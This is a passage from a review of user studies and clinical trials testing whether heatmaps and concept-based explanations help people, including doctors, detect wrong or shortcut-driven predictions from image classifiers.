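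A doctor who accepts a wrong label may have relied on the classifier, or she may have reached the same wrong diagnosis on her own. To tell the difference, researchers can ask for her diagnosis before she sees the prediction, or measure how accurate people are without the classifier. The two rates also don't measure people's reasons. A radiologist who rejects "COVID-19" because a heatmap highlights a letter in the corner gets a worse score if the patient turns out to be infected, even though she has found a real fault in the model. To find out whether people can verify the model, researchers have to ask them about the model as a whole.

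### Trust, confidence and satisfaction

Afroogh and colleagues define trust as psychological confidence in a system and reliance as practical dependence on it. Reliance can rest on consistent performance alone. They note that the American defence research agency DARPA, whose 2016 programme established explainable AI as a field, made users' trust its central objective. But trust helps only if people trust right predictions more than wrong ones. An explanation that makes every prediction more convincing raises $a$ and $w$ together, as in the example.

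Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) tested a system that explains its predictions in dermatologists' own terms in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*. The study had 116 participants, according to *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis*. The explanations significantly increased clinicians' confidence in their diagnoses and their trust in the system, compared with a conventional system. Chanda and colleagues did not claim a similar gain in accuracy, so the extra confidence may have extended to wrong diagnoses.

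Much of the medical evidence consists of people's ratings of explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review from 2026, rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, a survey, 97 clinicians gave Grad-CAM heatmaps high marks for trust and understandability. In another, 118 people without medical training each saw one of three kinds of explanation. Counterfactual images from GANterfactual did significantly better than the two heatmap methods on understanding, trust and satisfaction. Neither study's ratings show whether people would have caught a wrong prediction.

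*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested ways of making people think before they accepted a computer's suggestions about photographs of meals, such as having them decide first or wait for the suggestion. These reduced overreliance more than simply showing an explanation did, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

### Guessing a classifier's answers

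If an explanation shows people how a classifier works, they should become better at predicting what it will do. Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, tested this with photographs that an ImageNet classifier had misclassified. Crowd workers saw a photograph and its correct label, were told that the classifier had got it wrong, and chose the classifier's answer from five options. The other four were random ImageNet labels, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. Some workers also saw five heatmaps, made with three methods.

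In the first experiment, workers were right 81% of the time without heatmaps and 73% with them. The two conditions used different photographs, though, and most workers took part in both. The second experiment used the same 200 photographs in both conditions, with different workers in each. Shen and Huang also sorted the photographs by the probable cause of the mistake.

| Probable cause of the classifier's mistake | Photographs | Correct guesses without heatmaps | Correct guesses with heatmaps |
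|---|---|---|---|
| It used only part of the object | 44 | 52% | 57% |
| It named another object in the picture | 20 | 71% | 74% |
| The object resembled something else | 112 | 84% | 66% |
| It relied on the surroundings | 18 | 59% | 41% |
| All causes, including wrong labels in ImageNet | 200 | 73% | 63% |

The falls in the third and fourth rows were statistically significant, but the small rises in the first two were not. When one object resembles another, a person can guess the mistake by looking at the whole object, and heatmaps that black out much of it may distract them. The fall in the fourth row is more surprising, because if a classifier labels a bathroom without a curtain "shower curtain", a heatmap spread over the bathroom ought to be a clue that the label is wrong.

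The experiment tests whether heatmaps help people understand a mistake, not whether they help people catch one, because the workers already knew that every prediction was wrong. Showing five heatmaps at once may have confused the workers more than one good heatmap would have.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) had more encouraging results in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. They recruited 1,150 crowd workers for three tasks. In each of three rounds, a worker studied five pictures with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new pictures. Some workers saw heatmaps while studying, but nobody saw any during the tests, so a heatmap could help only by teaching something that applied to new pictures. A control group studied heatmaps that had nothing to do with the classifier.

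In the first task, the classifier told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. The second task used leaves from two plant families that people cannot easily tell apart by shape. The third used kit foxes and red foxes, which an ordinary ImageNet classifier often confused. The classifier had misclassified half of the dog and fox pictures, so knowing the animals was little help. The table gives the average share of correct predictions over the three tests.

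| Seen while studying | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| No heatmap | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Heatmap unrelated to the classifier | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| Plain gradients | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |

SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients for many noisy copies of a picture, helped significantly in the first two tasks. Grad-CAM was by far the best at revealing the reliance on background but did not help significantly with the leaves, where plain gradients did. None of the six methods tested helped with the foxes.

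Heatmaps can therefore help people learn a simple pattern in a classifier's errors, such as labeling dogs in snow as wolves. The workers learned this pattern by comparing many pictures, half of them misclassified, which is closer to auditing a model than to deciding whether to accept one prediction. A doctor usually sees one patient at a time and doesn't know which predictions are wrong.

### Can people recognise a faulty model?

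Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked people to judge whole models. The researchers trained some models to rely on a shortcut and checked that the training had worked. They counted a model as faulty if adding the shortcut to other pictures changed more than 85% of its answers to the label associated with the shortcut, and as sound if no shortcut changed more than 10% in this way.

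Two hundred people, about half of whom had trained a model, rated how likely they were to recommend each dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, TCAV scores for named concepts, the training pictures that had most influenced a prediction, or predictions alone. Only some of them learned beforehand that a model might rely on a shortcut.

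| Median recommendation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions alone | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had the warning and saw TCAV scores rejected the faulty model. A TCAV chart could list the shortcut by name, so these people knew both that something might be wrong and what to look for. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods was effective without a warning.

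Even without a warning, all three kinds of explanation significantly lowered people's willingness to recommend the faulty model, although the median rating of 3 was still in the middle of the scale. People who saw influential training pictures rated both models 3, so this explanation made them more sceptical of both without helping them tell the two apart. With SmoothGrad, people rated the faulty model lower than the sound one whether or not they had been warned. A one-point difference may not mean much, however, because people who were warned and saw only predictions preferred the faulty model.

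The researchers also compared heatmaps without involving people. One network estimated the stage of bone development from hand X-rays, using a hospital's tag printed on the image as a shortcut. The researchers scored how closely each heatmap resembled an ideal one that highlighted only the tag, with 1 for a perfect match. Four heatmap methods scored 0.65 to 0.81 for this network, and still scored 0.46 to 0.61 for a sound network that ignored the tag. A radiologist could therefore see a highlighted tag and reject a sound model. When the shortcut was a blurred background, the heatmaps did not reliably reveal it.

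*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes this way of measuring explanations and proposes scoring them by how well they distinguish models with a shortcut from models without one. By this measure, explanations often contain substantial information about previously unknown shortcuts, but in a form that people can't see. A program might be able to detect this information and alert the user, but the result doesn't help a radiologist who has only the heatmap.

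### Trials with doctors

In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, a randomised trial with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. According to The Hospitalist, the participants read nine cases of acute respiratory failure, each with symptoms, test results and a chest X-ray, and judged whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The first two cases came without a prediction, to measure how well people did alone. The next six came with a prediction, and the ninth came with advice from a hypothetical colleague.

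Of the 457 participants, 226 saw predictions with heatmaps and 231 saw only predictions. Three of the six predictions came from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one, according to Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023). One biased model gave patients aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* explains that this model's heatmaps highlighted signs of age such as low bone density. Another model associated being overweight with heart failure, and its heatmaps highlighted body fat. Participants' accuracy without any prediction was 73%.

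| Change in accuracy, in percentage points | Predictions alone | Predictions and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps made clinicians slightly more accurate with both models, so this trial gives no evidence that they increased overreliance. But with the biased model, the gain was only about two points, too small to distinguish from chance, and clinicians were still far less accurate than they had been without the model. When they saw the biased model's predictions without heatmaps, most of their loss in accuracy came from lower specificity, the share of patients without a disease whom clinicians correctly clear, so they were accepting diagnoses they would otherwise have ruled out.

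Taken at face value, the figures also show how often a model can go wrong before doctors do better without it. With predictions alone, the gains and losses cancel out when 20% of cases come from the biased model, since 0.8 × 2.9 is about equal to 0.2 × 11.3. With heatmaps, they cancel out at about 33%. That increase would be useful if a larger trial confirmed it, but it would come from a smaller average loss, and most of the harm from each biased prediction would remain.

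*Care to Explain?* (Prinster et al., 2024) compared two types of explanation with 220 physicians, including radiologists, who read chest X-rays with simulated AI advice. A local explanation highlighted the relevant part of the X-ray, while a global one showed similar X-rays from past cases. When the advice was correct, physicians were right 92.8% of the time with local explanations and 85.3% with global ones. When it was wrong, those figures fell to 23.6% and 26.1%. Some physicians would probably have misread those X-rays without advice, so overreliance doesn't explain every wrong answer. Compared with global explanations, local ones helped physicians accept correct advice but not reject wrong advice. They also reduced the time physicians spent considering the advice.

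Two other trials measured accuracy on right and wrong predictions together. In one, which the 2026 review rated as having a low risk of bias, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with a prediction, and 88.5% with a prediction and a SmoothGrad heatmap. The last increase, about seven of the 875 readings, was not statistically significant. It may not be due to the heatmaps, because the surgeons always saw them last.

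*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, a 2025 eye-tracking study, had a better result. Seventy-six dermatologists examined 16 images of melanomas and moles, and their balanced accuracy was 2.8 percentage points higher with detailed explanations in dermatological terms than with predictions alone. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of melanomas and the share of moles that people identify correctly. If half the images showed melanomas, the gain is roughly one more correct diagnosis for every two dermatologists.

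This is the best evidence that explanations in an expert's own vocabulary can improve diagnoses. But a gain of 2.8 points could come from rejecting more wrong predictions or from accepting more right ones. In the invented example, accuracy rose by more than twice as much while doctors caught half as many mistakes. Distinguishing these explanations would require the dermatologists' answers for the images the system misclassified, and a set of 16 images can contain only a few of those.

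### Types of explanation and types of reader

Heatmaps have produced the most consistent results, and these have been poor for catching individual mistakes. Heatmaps made lay people worse at guessing which wrong label a model had predicted, gave neurosurgeons little help beyond the prediction itself, and barely helped clinicians resist a biased model. Their clearest success was the husky task, where lay people had to learn how a classifier behaved over many pictures.

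Examples are the most common alternative to heatmaps, but studies of them disagree. Adebayo and colleagues report that Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) found heatmaps no more effective than showing people the most similar training pictures. In the trial by Prinster and colleagues, highlighting regions worked better than showing similar X-rays, but only when the advice was correct. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2022) tested heatmaps and classifiers that match parts of a picture to parts of training pictures. People tended to find the explanations convincing even when the predictions were wrong, and could not use them to tell right predictions from wrong ones.

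Explanations that use named concepts have worked better, both for the people judging dog classifiers and for the dermatologists. The level of detail also seems to matter. In crowdsourced experiments, people estimated a model's predictions best when the concepts were at an intermediate level of detail. For a mole, "abnormal" would be too coarse to check, while a list of thirty structures visible only under magnification might be too detailed to use. But these experiments measured how well people could predict the model's output, so the best level of detail for catching its mistakes might be different.

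Specialists can recognise an irrelevant reason, but trials don't support the hope that a brief visual explanation is enough for them. Jabbour's clinicians knew that pneumonia is not a disease of the bones, yet explanations that highlighted bone did not help them catch wrong predictions. *Human-Centered Explanations* (Finzel, 2024) argues that a highlighted region or short summary may be enough for experts, because they mostly look for structures that agree with what they already know. It argues that novices need more detail because they have to learn what the structures are. Both claims draw on psychological research into expertise, not on trials of explanations.

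No study here gave experts and lay people the same explanations and reported both groups' results separately for right and wrong predictions. Comparing the crowd workers who saw foxes with the neurosurgeons, for example, would not isolate the effect of expertise, because the pictures, the task and the quality of the classifier also differed.

### Why do explanations fail?

One possible reason explanations fail to help is that they are unfaithful to the model. This would account for the heatmaps that highlighted a hospital's tag when the network had ignored it. But it can't be the main problem in Jabbour's trial, where the heatmaps pointed to features that were irrelevant to the disease and that the researchers had chosen to be obvious. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected clinicians to notice that the model was behaving incorrectly.

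Colin and colleagues measured how faithful each heatmap was to the classifier by removing the most highlighted pixels step by step and recording how quickly the classifier's score fell. Methods that did better on this test were no more useful to people, and perhaps slightly less. This evidence is limited because the test's result depends on what replaces the removed pixels. Still, it suggests that improving faithfulness scores isn't enough to make heatmaps useful.

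The explanations may also be in terms that don't tell readers what the classifier responded to. This is the semantic gap in its third sense, between an explanation and what its reader takes it to mean. Colin and colleagues measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. The more similar they were, the less the heatmaps helped, and for the foxes they were very similar with every method. Knowing that the ears matter doesn't help when both foxes have ears and the classifier responds to some detail of their shape. The complexity of the heatmaps, measured by how well they compressed as image files, explained much less of the difference in how helpful they were.

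This fits the better results for named concepts, but three tasks are too few to establish it. Another difference is that the husky classifier followed a rule anyone could learn from 15 pictures, whereas the fox classifier's mistakes may not have followed any simple rule. In that case, even a heatmap with a perfect caption might not have helped. Vocabulary also can't fully explain Jabbour's result. A clinician can see from a heatmap over the bones that the model relied on the wrong part of the image, even without the words "this patient is old".

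Another possible explanation is confirmation bias. Chanda and colleagues warn that a dermatologist who finds a suspicious structure in the highlighted part of a mole will assume the system used it, although a heatmap can't confirm this. Finzel's account of experts suggests they may be especially prone to this, since people who look for familiar structures often find some. In Müller's railway experiment, too, participants rated the same kind of explanation much higher when they agreed with the label.

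However, explanations can cause confirmation bias only if people read them, and they may not. Chanda and colleagues mention an earlier large study in which medical professionals mostly ignored the explanations. A clinician who misread the heatmap and one who never looked at it would give the same wrong answer in Jabbour's trial, so its accuracy figures can't distinguish the two. Researchers could tell them apart by showing clinicians false explanations. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a test of this kind for insulin doses. In ten cases, the researchers kept the recommended dose but secretly shuffled the reasons for it, after experts had checked that the shuffled reasons were not plausible. If doctors make the same decisions when the reasons are nonsensical, the reasons can't have been influencing them. The same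 test would be easy to run with heatmaps.

The remaining explanation for overreliance is lack of time. Jabbour's participants followed the biased model even in a web survey, so overreliance doesn't require a busy hospital ward. But people may hurry through surveys as well. The eye-tracking study found that dermatologists' eyes paused on more points when they disagreed with the system, which the researchers interpret as greater mental effort. If disagreeing takes more work, a tired doctor has a reason to agree. Buçinca and colleagues reduced overreliance with designs that slowed people down or made them commit to an answer first. That result is consistent with both haste and confirmation bias, because someone who has already written down "benign" has less reason to search the highlighted area for signs of melanoma. None of the trials with doctors varied the time available.
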